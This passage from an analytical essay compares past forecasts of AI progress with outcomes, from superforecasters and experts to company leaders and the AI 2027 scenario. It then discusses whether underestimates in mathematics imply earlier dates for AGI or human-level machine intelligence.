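Todd chose which forecasts to compare and assessed his own. He concluded that he had been too cautious, which is not the verdict a self-serving judge would choose for someone accused of hype. A larger problem is that the comparison covers one short period in which AI progress sped up. The most optimistic group will look best in such a period whether or not it knows more than the others. If progress had stalled in 2025, the ranking might have been reversed.

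The superforecasters were not always the slowest. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that they were the most optimistic group about when AI would beat them at forecasting itself. Their median date was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. The statistician Nate Silver had guessed 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen one or two, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*

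Even 2028 may have been too late a forecast for when AI would match superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that AI had probably done so on a test about events whose outcomes nobody yet knows. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' work, but the objection is reasonable. The institute admits that its comparison with the 2024 scores becomes less reliable over time.

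### Recent dates that came too early

Driverless cars are the best-known recent case of excessive optimism. In April 2019 Elon Musk told investors that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but in 2020 it had none. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, but they arrived years later and in much smaller numbers than the industry had promised.

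AI Forecast Ledger, a small website that grades what it calls "the loudest public predictions about AI", lists other misses in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). By September 2026 it had settled five predictions. The one success was the olympiad gold medal. The four failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists unnecessary by 2021 and Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A list of loud predictions will contain many exaggerated ones, so one success in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general.

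Another forecast listed as a failure shows how much the verdict depends on the scoring method. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months (Fore, 2025, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*). He expected it to be writing essentially all code within a year. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research read the claim in the most generous way, as applying only to Anthropic, and still doubted seven months later that it had come true.

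The technology blog Daring Fireball had saved the prediction, planning to laugh at it a year later. Its *Claim Chowder* (2026) instead concluded that Amodei "wasn’t exactly right" but had not been far off. A pass-or-fail score treats this forecast and Simon's as equally wrong, although one was late by months and the other by decades. This is why the Ledger and Todd can reach different conclusions about company leaders from much the same facts.

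Scenarios with many dated details can be checked more precisely. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their group's own very aggressive scenario and found that progress on its quantitative predictions was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July they had raised this estimate to about 75%. The scenario predicted progress too early, but most other forecasters predicted it too late by a larger margin. The scenario also underestimated how much AI companies would earn. Todd notes that it had the largest one earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

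### Whether the errors carry over to AGI

The recent errors are a reason to move the mid-century date earlier only if their causes also affect forecasts of AGI. It would be a mistake to apply the same size of error directly to those forecasts. Researchers expected a major result in mathematics to take about 17 times as long as it did. If their 2023 forecast of a 24-year wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had been wrong by the same factor, HLMI would have arrived in early 2025.

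HLMI requires machines to do every task, so it arrives only when they master the last one. Suppose a researcher in 2024 expected the last three tasks to be plumbing in 2045, management in 2050 and mathematics in 2054. The researcher's date for HLMI would be 2054. If machines master mathematics in 2026 and the other dates stay the same, HLMI moves only to 2050. But if the researcher decides all the waits from 2024 should have been half as long, management and HLMI both move to 2037. The change in the HLMI forecast therefore depends on whether researchers misjudged AI in general or mainly mathematics.

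Some of the evidence suggests that forecasters underestimated AI progress in general. They also expected slower progress than occurred on programming and reading tests, and slower growth in revenue, which depends on what customers will pay and not on a test score. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that it had passed $100 billion by July. Most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but it assisted with 5.7%. These misses are in the same direction as the one in mathematics, though much smaller.

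In mathematics, AI produced new ideas almost as soon as it achieved high test scores, which also removed one of the better reasons for expecting a long wait. Many people, including Todd, had thought that new ideas would come much later. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have said it was time to panic if AI solved Millennium problems. Aaronson has little patience with people who now say that they always expected this and choose some new feat as the real test.

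The opposing view is that AI systems master tests with checkable answers first, because developers can automatically reward the attempts that work. Most of the abilities that arrived early fit this pattern, since programs can also be tested automatically and even forecasting has a long supply of past questions with known answers. If automatic rewards are the main reason for the success in mathematics, that success is a poor guide to work such as managing a hospital, where nobody can reward attempts this way.

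Not all forecasts underestimated the pace of AI progress. Robots lagged behind expectations in Levermore's review, and driverless cars have too. Most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's 372 papers, although he expects some uses to follow once people understand the ideas in them.

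Revenue is the hardest fact to reconcile with this view, because companies would not spend $100 billion a year on systems that could only pass tests. But a good deal of that money could come from programmers, whose work is among the easiest to check. On balance, the record supports an earlier date for AGI more than for HLMI or FAOL, because AGI needs only intellectual work, while the other two also need machines that can do physical tasks such as folding laundry and driving trucks.

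The record of earlier forecasts is less helpful for deciding whom to believe about the distant future. In the 2022 tournament, people who did well on the short-term questions held no consistent position on the long-term risks. The typical participant also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The rule had an advantage because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, but a forecaster who departs from the trend in either direction should still have a good reason.

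Several forecasts that come due soon will test the two views on tasks whose results can't be checked quickly. The 2016 respondents expected machines to drive trucks as well as people by 2027 and do retail sales work as well by 2031. If machines reach that level only long after those dates, the error in mathematics was probably a special case. Participants in the tournament also forecast what share of people in rich countries would still be in the labour force in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and domain experts gave 9%.
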